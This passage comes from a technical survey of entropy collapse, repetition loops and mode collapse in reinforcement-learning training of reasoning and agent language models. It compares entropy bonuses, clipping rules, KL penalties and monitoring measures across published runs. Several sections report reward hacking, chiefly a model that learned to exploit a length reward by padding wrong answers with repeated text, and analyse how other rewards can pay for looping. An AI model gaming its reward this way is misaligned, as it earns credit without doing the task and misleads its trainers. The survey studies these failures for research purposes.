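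Their analysis suggests computing the reward only on a fixed-size final part of the response. Before training, confidence in the last part of a response predicted accuracy much better than confidence in the first part. With this reward, a loop couldn't dilute earlier uncertainty, but a response that ended in a loop would still be rewarded. Confidence in the answer tokens alone predicted accuracy poorly.

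### Rewards for length

A reward can also favor repetition without measuring confidence. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained a Llama and a Qwen model with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models had already learned long reasoning from a larger model's solutions. Their responses grew longer until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy then fell, at some points to nearly zero. The share of responses over the limit leveled off below 100%, presumably because a cut-off response receives no reward.

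The "cosine reward" was designed to control response length. Among correct responses, shorter ones receive a higher reward. Among wrong responses, longer ones receive a smaller penalty, to encourage longer reasoning on problems that the model can't yet solve. Responses that reach the length limit receive a separate penalty. The cosine reward stabilized both length and training accuracy, and improved results on other benchmarks.

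With enough training, the model also learned to exploit the length reward by repeating itself to make its responses to hard questions longer. If the reward for a wrong answer rises along half a cosine wave, from −1 at length zero to 0 at the length limit, a wrong response at a quarter of the limit earns −0.85 and one at three quarters earns −0.15. When every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training on the group pushes the policy toward longer responses. Repeating earlier text is an easy way to produce them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues used as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common at the same time.

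A plain right-or-wrong reward would have given that group no update. The length reward does produce an update, and a model can earn that reward by looping. This happens on the hard problems where most models already loop most. Giving longer correct answers a higher reward was even worse and made length grow explosively.

### Scoring each step, or agreement with a teacher

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also reward repetition, depending on how training combines the scores. A true statement is still true when the model repeats it, so a score for correctness alone won't fall. If nine steps of a solution score 0.8 each and a tenth scores 0.99, a reward that sums the scores grows by 0.99 with each further copy of the best step. A reward that averages them rises from 0.82 to 0.97 after 90 copies, and a reward equal to the lowest score doesn't change. Copying also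 earns nothing if each step's reward is the change in the estimated chance of success, because those changes add up to the final estimate minus the initial one.

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with agreement between a student and a teacher. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes a probability for each token in it. Training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Whether this rewards loops depends on how well the student can match the teacher and how training credits later tokens.

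Suppose the teacher would enter a certain loop with probability 0.001, and then gives each looped token a probability of 0.99 where the student gives 0.999. For a student that always loops for 1,000 tokens, the total divergence is:

ln(1/0.001) + 1,000 × 0.0067 ≈ 14 nats

A student that can copy the teacher exactly has a divergence of zero, so looping raises it. But if an imperfect student has an unavoidable divergence of 0.1 nats per token on ordinary text, it accumulates 100 nats over 1,000 tokens, and looping gives a much lower total. The divergence is low in a loop because the teacher, given text that already repeats, also predicts more repetition. Pipis and colleagues observed this when QwQ-32B continued its student's muddled text and got stuck in the same place all five times.

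Updating each token only on the disagreement at that token can remove the incentive to repeat. The student then gets no credit for the easy agreement that follows, and the update at the token where it enters the loop pushes its probability of doing so back toward the teacher's 0.001. Once the loop is running, student and teacher nearly agree, so later updates do little to push the student out of it. Averaging the divergence over the whole response and crediting every token with the result brings the incentive back, for the same reason as with average entropy.

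### Rewards that charge for repetition

Yeo and colleagues reduced the padding by penalizing repeated n-grams. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens themselves instead of to the whole response, probably because a penalty on the whole response also counts against any useful reasoning that came before the repetition.

The timing of the penalty should also matter, because updates weaken as entropy falls. Penalizing a looped token that had a probability of 0.999 has about 1/250 the effect of penalizing a token that was one of two equally likely options. Most of the correction therefore has to come from the first one or two copies, before self-reinforcement makes the loop nearly certain.

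A reward can also penalize loops without measuring repetition. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that ended up writing one character under the entropy reward, produced much less gibberish when Zhao and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers. A nonsense response contains no answer, so it scored lower than any correct response. In the code study, the test-based reward likewise kept the repetition ratio at 0.002. But this indirect penalty disappears when every response to a problem is wrong or when the loop starts after the right answer.

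An explicit penalty covers both cases, but like DRY, it can suppress repetition that the task needs. An n-gram penalty also misses loops whose wording changes. Under a reward for length, a policy that learned to produce such loops would receive the extra reward without the penalty.

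## Experiments with entropy bonuses, clipping and reference anchoring

A penalty on repeated text addresses only one kind of collapse. In RLVR, researchers have mostly tried broader controls, which either keep the policy's entropy up or keep the policy near a reference model.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without such a control, using GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Entropy fell in much the same way with one update per batch, when clipping has no effect.

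### The plain entropy bonus

The plain bonus adds entropy, multiplied by a fixed coefficient α, to the objective. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested several values of α on the same model. An α of 0.001 eased the collapse, but at 0.002 entropy kept rising late in training. An α of −0.001 made the collapse worse. The variety of the responses correlated with entropy at 0.88. The bonus also made the model less overconfident.

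In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus, at 50.4% versus 51.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 46.5% versus 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

*TRE* (2026) attributes the problem to the size of the vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens. Suppose the sensible next tokens have a total probability of 0.9999 and 0.5 nats of entropy among themselves, and 150,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.0001 equally. Raising the unsuitable tokens' total probability to 0.001 adds only 0.017 nats of entropy and leaves each of them with a probability below one in 100 million, but it reduces the chance that a 1,000-token response contains none of them from 90% to 37%.

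The same example suggests why entropy can keep rising. Suppose a single unsuitable token ruins an answer that would otherwise earn 1, and the bonus adds 0.01 per nat of entropy at every token. While the probability leaking to unsuitable tokens is below about 0.0017 per token, the reward pushes it down harder than the bonus pushes it up. Above that point, most responses fail anyway, so further leakage lowers the expected reward only slightly and the bonus drives the leak higher. Once every response in a group is wrong, the reward has no effect, and entropy is limited only by its maximum of ln 150,000, or 11.9 nats. Under these assumptions there are two attractors, one with clean text and one with gibberish.

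*TRE* reports that on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, α = 0.01 lowered performance by 30% even at the shortest horizon, 32 steps. If leaked tokens caused the whole loss, the leak must have been about 1.1% per step, far more than in the example.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for the weak results of entropy bonuses. It proves a performance bound for training without a bonus, then shows that adding one can fail to improve on that bound when there are very many possible responses and few good ones.

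### Adjusting the bonus, and choosing where it applies

An adaptive bonus changes its strength as training proceeds. The version in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* comes from the Skywork Open Reasoner 1 project and has a target entropy δ:

α = c if H < δ, and 0 otherwise

After each step, c rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount otherwise. With the target δ set to the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats, entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook the run without a bonus, which had leveled off early. A model can therefore gain accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy, unlike in the uncontrolled runs to which Cui and colleagues fitted their exchange curve.

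A second change limits the entropy bonus to plausible tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* computes it only over the tokens that top-p sampling would keep. The method in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* rescales the probabilities over a smaller set of tokens before computing entropy, and adjusts the strength of the bonus automatically. Both methods remove the incentive to shift probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

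Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, also limit the bonus to certain positions in a response. Many tokens merely complete a word or a formula, and uncertainty there adds nothing useful. For each position, the method takes the top-p tokens and computes two numbers between 0 and 1:

s₁ = entropy / ln(number of tokens kept)

s₂ = 2 / (1 + p₁/p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, and the position's score is s₁ + 0.3 · s₂. A position with two equally likely tokens scores 1.3, and one with a 90–10 split scores 0.53. Roughly the top fifth of positions in a response get most of the bonus. In a sample solution, words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let" got high weights. A separate penalty applies only when the weighted entropy falls below a set fraction of its initial value.

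Entropy still fell quickly at the start, but then leveled off, while under GRPO it kept falling. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its results over five mathematics benchmarks. The majority-vote score uses the most common of 8 to 32 answers:

| Method | Average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 35.5% |
| Plain bonus | 31.1% | 37.0% |
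| Clip-Cov | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| KL-Cov | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Another adaptive bonus | 32.4% | 38.7% |
| PAEC | 32.7% | 41.6% |
| PAEC without position weights | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| PAEC without the entropy floor | 31.2% | 38.8% |

PAEC's lead in average accuracy over the other adaptive bonus is negligible. Its lead in majority voting is larger, at 2.9 points, but two of those points come from three AIME problems. Yang and colleagues also report higher pass@k curves for PAEC on the 2025 AIME and MATH-500.

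### Holding back a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods from Cui and colleagues, leave the reward alone and change which tokens receive a full update. Both start from a token's contribution to the covariance that lowers entropy:

c = (ln π − average ln π) · (A − average A)

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the two rules, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-Cov takes a small random sample of the tokens whose c is within a set range and gives the sampled tokens no gradient. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the updates of the tokens with the highest c.

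Clip-Cov can act on very few tokens. In an agent training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), its share was 0.0002, with c between 1 and 5, so it would drop the updates on about 51 tokens in a batch of 256,000. Several other attempts to control entropy had failed, but with Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated with decreasing amplitude and then declined slowly from 0.73 to 0.64 nats.

With that range, Clip-Cov mainly stops training from suppressing rare tokens in responses that failed. Suppose entropy is 0.3 nats, so the average of ln π is about −0.3. Even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above that average, so it would need an advantage of 3.3 to reach c = 1. GRPO with groups of eight can't produce an advantage above 2.65. A token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −1 has a c of 4.3. At 0.7 nats, as in the agent run, common tokens in successful responses can reach c = 1 too.

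Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* are consistent with this. In failed responses, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. The study set each cutoff separately, so these figures compare how concentrated the covariance is, not its total.

Besides protecting rare tokens, training can keep entropy up by giving less weight to tokens with positive advantages. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, final entropy was 0.88 nats after training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, and 0.015 nats after training only on those with zero or positive advantages. The paper's method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls by 0.05 when entropy is below target and rises by 0.05 when it is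 above. This held entropy near its target of 0.2.

### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues estimate each token's effect on entropy and sort the tokens into those that raise it and those that lower it. Let U be the total increase from the first group and D the total decrease from the second. Their method, OPEFO, computes:

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

The method multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If the entropy-lowering total D is 3 and the entropy-raising total U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero.

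OPEFO adds no bonus and needs no clipping, so it works with one update per batch. Xu and colleagues report that it had the most stable entropy of the methods they tested and the best results across two Qwen models and six mathematics benchmarks.

However, the rule has no target entropy. It is designed to hold entropy at its current level, so it cannot restore entropy that a policy has already lost, and small errors in the estimates can add up. It can also slow learning. If D is 100 times U, updates that lower entropy shrink to 2% of their size, even when they make a correct step more reliable. If no token raises entropy, λ is 1 and the batch produces no update.

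Chen and colleagues instead make entropy follow a schedule. Their clipping limits are wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. Varying the upper limit this way raises entropy, while varying the lower limit reduces it. The schedule that raised entropy and then lowered it beat GRPO's six-benchmark average by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.8 on Phi-4 and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Clip-Higher, a simpler method that only raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%, did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B.

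### The controls side by side

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* offers the broadest comparison. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty, sampled 64 answers to each test problem and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
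| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Dropping random positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |

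Accuracy hardly depends on the method, but pass@64 varies more. Including variants not listed here, five trained models ended with entropy below 0.03 nats and nine with entropy above 0.18 nats. Average accuracy is nearly the same in the low-entropy group (44.3%) and the high-entropy group (44.2%), but average pass@64 is lower in the low-entropy group (70.2% versus 73.5%).

Part of that difference is variety that the model had before training. On MATH-500, it solved 95.6% of the 500 problems at least once in 64 attempts before training and 90.8% after GRPO with four updates per batch. With Clip-Cov it solved 95.8%, which is 25 more problems than with GRPO.

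Using each batch for only one update preserved nearly as much pass@64 as Clip-Cov and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Dropping random positive-advantage tokens matched Clip-Cov's accuracy, so if choosing tokens carefully matters, it seems to matter only for pass@64. These comparisons have two weaknesses. The entropy figures come from the end of training, while the scores come from whichever checkpoint did best on the 2025 AIME, which is also one of the five benchmarks. The scores of different methods are also close enough that another random seed could reorder many of them.

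Higher entropy on mathematics didn't preserve variety elsewhere. On code and instruction-following tests, average pass@64 fell from 55.3% before training to 52.5% under GRPO, 49.3% under Clip-Higher, and 44.3% in the run with the highest entropy, which used only zero or negative advantages. Chen and colleagues found mixed effects outside mathematics. Clip-Cov scored 4 points higher than GRPO on programming problems but nearly 10 points lower on the hardest subset of GPQA, the science test.

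### How the KL penalty enters the update

A KL penalty depends on its implementation as much as on its strength. A program can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. With ρ = π_ref/π for a sampled token, two common estimates are:

K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both are correct on average. The program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics in all four ways, with penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1:

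| | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable | Often unstable |
| K3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable |

Only putting the K1 estimate of KL divergence in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the model close to the reference. Each update pushes down the log-probability of every sampled token with equal weight, as a constant negative reward would.

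Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.01. An anchor should make the token more likely. K1 is −3.9, so subtracting it raises the reward for choosing the token. But ρ is 50 and K3 is 45.1, so subtracting K3 lowers the reward for a token that the policy already chooses too rarely. As the token becomes rarer, the penalty for choosing it grows.

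GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where it has the gradient of a forward KL penalty at each token. This trained stably but scored lower than putting K1 in the reward. At a strength of 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on science tests, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss.

With either stable version, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the samples come from an older copy of the policy. A strength of 0.005 stabilized asynchronous training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty.

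### Which divergence to use

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls the usual reverse KL penalty a primary cause of declines in pass@k. It replaces the penalty with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence and reports higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO. The experiments tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries.

The improvement may be real even if the diagnosis is wrong. The GRPO runs in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* had no KL penalty, yet pass@64 on MATH-500 still fell with two or four updates per batch, though it rose slightly with one. So reverse KL isn't necessary for pass@64 to fall. The forward penalty's optimum also doesn't favor rare correct answers, because answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

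The paper calls its penalty "rehearsal", which points to a better explanation. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it can keep training the policy on solutions that the policy no longer samples. Reward and reverse KL are estimated from the policy's own samples, so they can't train it on those solutions, which is the main reason a narrow policy stays narrow.

This doesn't conflict with the weaker results for K3 in the loss. That version has a forward KL gradient at each token, but only in contexts the policy produced. Shah and colleagues also compared average accuracy, not pass@k.

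### Removing the anchor from a large model

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without any human-written solutions. To save computation, they tested the KL penalty on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. With it, entropy stayed at a healthy level and the reward rose steadily.

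Large training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In the run without the penalty, this gap also grew without limit before the crash. The growing gap could have caused both the loss of variety and the loss of reward, so the run doesn't show that the first caused the second.

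A second test by Tang and colleagues makes that more plausible. They changed how the update compares the two programs' probabilities. With the standard calculation, the gap between those probabilities exploded, entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed within about 800 steps. Training stayed stable with their corrected calculation, so a numerical error was enough to determine whether the run collapsed.

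The penalty was also very weak, with a strength of 0.0001, and the latest checkpoint replaced the reference model every 400 steps. With K3 in the loss, the average pull on any token's score is at most 0.0001. Such a penalty can slow the policy's drift but can't keep the policy near the original model, because each replacement resets the penalty to zero.

Tang and colleagues later dropped the KL penalty. They first retrained the trillion-parameter base model on short, correct solutions from the first stage, which closed most of the numerical gap. A second stage of reinforcement learning without the penalty was then stable and raised accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 88.1% to 92.5%. Anchoring was therefore useful while training was numerically fragile, but large-scale RLVR doesn't always need it.

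### Is entropy the right thing to control?

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The ranking by accuracy didn't follow the ranking by entropy. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest average accuracy.

GTPO, a variant of GRPO, is the extreme case. Its entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training, yet it scored about as well as GRPO when each model gave a single greedy answer:

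| | MATH-500 accuracy | Pass@64 | Solution methods retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 7B, before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

The last column shows the effective number of different valid solution methods relative to the number before training. GTPO kept the fewest methods and had the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. Near-zero entropy was thus compatible with good greedy accuracy, but it came with a loss of variety. Among the trained models with a reported pass@64, those that kept more methods generally scored higher on it. The rank correlation was 0.81 for six small models and 1 for five larger ones, but eleven models, each trained with a single seed, are too few to establish a general rule.

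Total entropy is a poor measure of useful variety partly because it includes variety among wrong responses. If p is the probability of a right response, sequence entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(right or wrong) + p · H(right responses) + (1 − p) · H(wrong responses)

The earlier policy, with four right responses and a hundred wrong ones, is right 20% of the time. Its entropy is 4.46 nats, of which 0.50 comes from uncertainty about whether a response is right or wrong, 0.28 from variety among right responses, and 3.68 from variety among wrong ones.

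The trained models show a similar imbalance in per-token entropy. In all 12 models, wrong responses had higher entropy than right ones, even on the same questions, and the difference was statistically significant in 10. A bonus that raises entropy everywhere may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong responses.

Monitoring entropy can also miss another kind of failure. The 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000, and never recovered. The study's results table gives 72.8% for the earlier step, so the starting level is uncertain. Over the same period, responses grew until they filled the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The study didn't measure loops, so it is unclear whether repetition filled these responses.

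The failed policy was close to an absorbing state. At an accuracy of 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups of eight contain a right answer, so nearly every group has equal rewards and produces no update. Clip-Cov can't bring back a lost behavior, because it only removes updates. Response length and the share of groups with unequal rewards would have shown the problem more directly than average entropy.

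## Observations from reasoning and agent training runs

Reports on larger training runs, such as the study of the failed Clip-Cov run, often don't show whether the bad responses were loops. Developers usually log reward, entropy and response length, but few count repetition, so it can be hard to tell afterward what kind of collapse occurred.

### Stopping loops while the model writes

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists poor readability and language mixing, especially of English and Chinese, among the model's faults. A measure of repetition or low entropy could miss both faults, because neither is a loss of variety. DeepSeek began training the next model on thousands of readable examples and also trained it for consistent language.

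MiniMax used a rule to stop pathological loops when it trained MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model that can reason for up to 80,000 tokens. According to an online summary of the MiniMax-M1 report, the rule ended a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. It was also meant to keep gradients stable.

The rule works because the tokens in a loop soon become nearly certain. Ordinary text also contains many near-certain tokens, but any less certain token resets the count, so false alarms should be rare unless the model is copying something very long.

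Missed loops are more likely. If every looped token has a probability of 0.999, pure sampling picks a different token about once per 1,000 tokens. Even if the text returns to the loop immediately each time, an unbroken run of 3,000 looped tokens takes about 19,000 tokens to appear on average. At a probability of 0.998, it takes about 200,000, which is more than the model can write. A loop never triggers the rule if the token at one of its positions always has a probability below 0.99, or if its wording keeps changing enough to create uncertain tokens.

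The concern about gradients makes sense even though each looped token has little effect. An update changes a sampled token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so 3,000 tokens with a probability of 0.995 contribute as much in total as 30 tokens with a probability of 0.5. In a loop, the changes also go in nearly the same direction because the contexts are nearly identical.

### From cut-off responses to missing updates

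Unless something stops it, a repetition loop usually runs until the response is cut off at the length limit, which makes right answers rarer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of the responses it finishes, and cut-off responses are always wrong. If the share of responses cut off rises from 7% to 47%, the share of groups of eight with at least one right answer falls from 54% to 35%. The groups without a right answer get no update from a right-or-wrong reward.

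In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2027) saw a rise of this size with two variants of GRPO while training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with a limit of 2,048 tokens. One variant, which they call DAPO-style, averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. The other, Dr. GRPO, divides the loss by a fixed length and doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

| | DAPO-style | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
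| Training responses at the limit, steps 201–300 | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Training responses at the limit, last 100 steps | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| Average length of finished responses, same periods | 672 → 494 tokens | 668 → 497 tokens |
| Test accuracy of cut-off responses | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy of finished responses | about 14% | about 14% |

From these figures, cut-off responses rose from about 18% to about 79% of the DAPO-style run's tokens. These responses still counted toward the loss, so most of the tokens in that run's loss eventually came from text that rarely led to a right answer.

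Ordinary GRPO, which averages the loss within each response, kept cut-offs below 8% on the test problems. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the loss formulas. Under ordinary GRPO, each token of a wrong 2,000-token response gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 500-token response. The two variants remove this reduction, which should discourage long wrong responses. Each variant had only one run, though, so the result may not repeat.

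In Yu and colleagues' training run, finished responses became shorter while more responses were cut off, so the model wasn't simply writing more on every problem. The cut-off responses could have been loops, but Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the text was repetitive. It could also be that more responses to hard problems were cut off, so those that finished were mostly short responses to easy problems.

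In testing, about 40% of each variant's responses reached the length limit, but only 22% to 25% lacked a final answer in the required format. If both figures come from the same checkpoint, at least a third of the cut-off responses had already given an answer and kept writing. The training checker scored the last complete answer, even in a cut-off response, so a response that continued after a correct answer could still earn the full reward.

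Even in stable runs, many groups produce no update. In the ordinary GRPO runs, all eight responses earned the same reward in 45% of groups. Using another signal to update on these groups can make the model worse. ERPO adds a term for how far each token's probability has moved from the reference model, and gives it the sign of the response's advantage. When Yu and colleagues removed the sign, accuracy on the AMC competition problems fell to 0%. They suggest that groups with equal rewards then still produced full-size updates, which reinforced departures from the reference model regardless of reward.

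Counting cut-off responses is also not enough to tell whether a model is working well. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a heavily pruned Qwen model (with many of its original 9 billion weights removed) that hit the length limit in only 7% of its AIME responses, yet solved none of the problems in 2,048 attempts at each. The paper's repetition scores cover only finished responses, so they leave out any loop that ran to the limit.

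Some developers interrupt long reasoning to get an answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning and prompts for the answer, because exploding length harms training stability. Their usual setup allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. An interrupted response can still be right or wrong, so its group of responses keeps its learning signal. But a count of cut-off responses misses loops that were interrupted this way.

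Their full recipe also dropped prompts on which all responses earned the same reward. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with this recipe for 7,400 steps without a KL penalty, its accuracy closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run. Long runs therefore don't always lead to accuracy collapse, although average accuracy can't show whether the model's responses stayed varied.

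In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models with a length limit that they raised in stages and a repetition penalty that adapts during training. They credit the penalty with reducing redundant text and making training more stable.

### One search agent in five versions

Agents add another complication, because each response depends on what a tool or a website returned before it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The five versions differed mainly in how they controlled entropy:

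| Version | Control | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| 2 | Large entropy bonus | Rose until the text was incoherent |
| 3 | Smaller entropy bonus | Unclear, because the accounts differ |
| 4 | Clip-Higher | Fell later than in version 1 |
| 5 | Clip-Cov | Swung up and down, then drifted from 0.73 to 0.64 |

In version 1, Verma describes the responses in each group becoming so similar that their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. The run didn't crash and could have looked healthy. This description fits mode collapse with a loss of learning signal but doesn't include repetition loops.

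The record of the later versions is less reliable. For version 3, one part of the book describes a return to low entropy and another describes a slower explosion. The plotted curves connect a few logged values, and Verma filled in the shape between them. The log therefore supports the claim that version 5 ended at a much higher entropy than version 1, but it is weak evidence for the exact path entropy took.

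It is also unclear how much the higher entropy improved accuracy. Version 5 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but that test used only about 36 questions. Two evaluations with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. Verma still found version 5 the best of the family, but warns that its responses deteriorated later in training.

A code-fixing agent collapsed much faster. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model, rewarding it only when all tests passed, and its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens instead of repeating in a loop. A later version stayed stable for 146 steps but learned nothing.

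In several failed search runs with separately scored reward components, the number of turns per question jumped, and the reward fell about 15 steps later. Based on those runs, Verma suggests a rule of thumb of saving a checkpoint when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual value.

### Measuring whether responses depend on the prompt

An agent's responses can also stop depending on its situation while remaining varied. To detect this template collapse, Wang and colleagues take responses already sampled during training and compute the model's probability of each one given every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of responses for which the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, responses that don't depend on the prompt would give an accuracy of 1/64, or 1.56%.

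A second measure estimates the mutual information between prompt and response. For a response z to prompt x, with P prompts in the batch, it starts from:

ln π(z | x) − ln[ (1/P) Σ π(z | x_j) ]

Suppose there are two prompts, and a response has a log probability of −100 under its own prompt and −103 under the other. The result is 0.64 nats. If both log probabilities are −100, the result is zero. The maximum for P prompts is ln P, which is 0.69 nats for two prompts. For training logs, Wang and colleagues divide by response length, rescale the values and average them over time.

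In the main tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Without the proposed remedy, retrieval accuracy fell early while entropy spiked. Responses also became shorter across eight environments. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better indicator, but it still leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. A response that copies the question and then follows a fixed template would also score well on mutual information.

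Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose responses earn nearly equal rewards. On these prompts, the reward provides little training signal, while the KL penalty and the entropy bonus act as strongly as on other prompts. When they sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied, the gradient from the reward grew with that variation, while the gradient from the other two terms stayed flat.

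The entropy bonus is the more plausible cause of the two, because it pulls toward the same uniform policy for every prompt. A KL penalty pulls toward the reference model's response to each prompt, so it should preserve any dependence on the prompt that the reference model had, though it could still slow the learning of new dependence.

The remedy is to rank prompts by how much their rewards vary and train only on the top ones, typically those that account for 90% of the total variance. With PPO, an older policy gradient method, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% and on a navigation task called FrozenLake from 67.0% to 77.9%. On two mathematics tasks, where success was already above 92%, it made almost no difference.

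In another test, four models each trained on a different quarter of the prompts. The less the rewards varied, the worse both performance and mutual information were. This supports the idea that a lack of reward signal leads to template collapse. It doesn't show that the KL penalty or the bonus is the cause, because a model also learns less from prompts with nearly equal rewards without either term.

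### Entropy that surges and falls again

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that entropy rose and fell repeatedly in agents trained on household tasks and online shopping, rather than settling at one level as it would with the simplest kind of attractor. Entropy fell as the models learned to call tools in the right format, then surged, subsided and surged again. This happened with Qwen and Llama models and with two training methods, GRPO and GIGPO.

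Their explanation starts from the similarity between right and wrong attempts. Agents' attempts share much of their format and many of their actions, so an update that makes a wrong attempt less probable can also make right ones less probable. Let c_j be the average dot product between the gradient of attempt j's log probability and those of all attempts in the group, including itself. For a small step, the average log probability of the group changes in proportion to:

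Σ A_j c_j

Suppose two right attempts each have an advantage of +1 and c = 2, while two wrong ones each have an advantage of −1 and c = 3. The sum of advantage times c is 4 − 6 = −2, so on average the attempts become less probable. If the most probable attempts lose the most, entropy rises. This is the covariance relation from Cui and colleagues, with the sign reversed.

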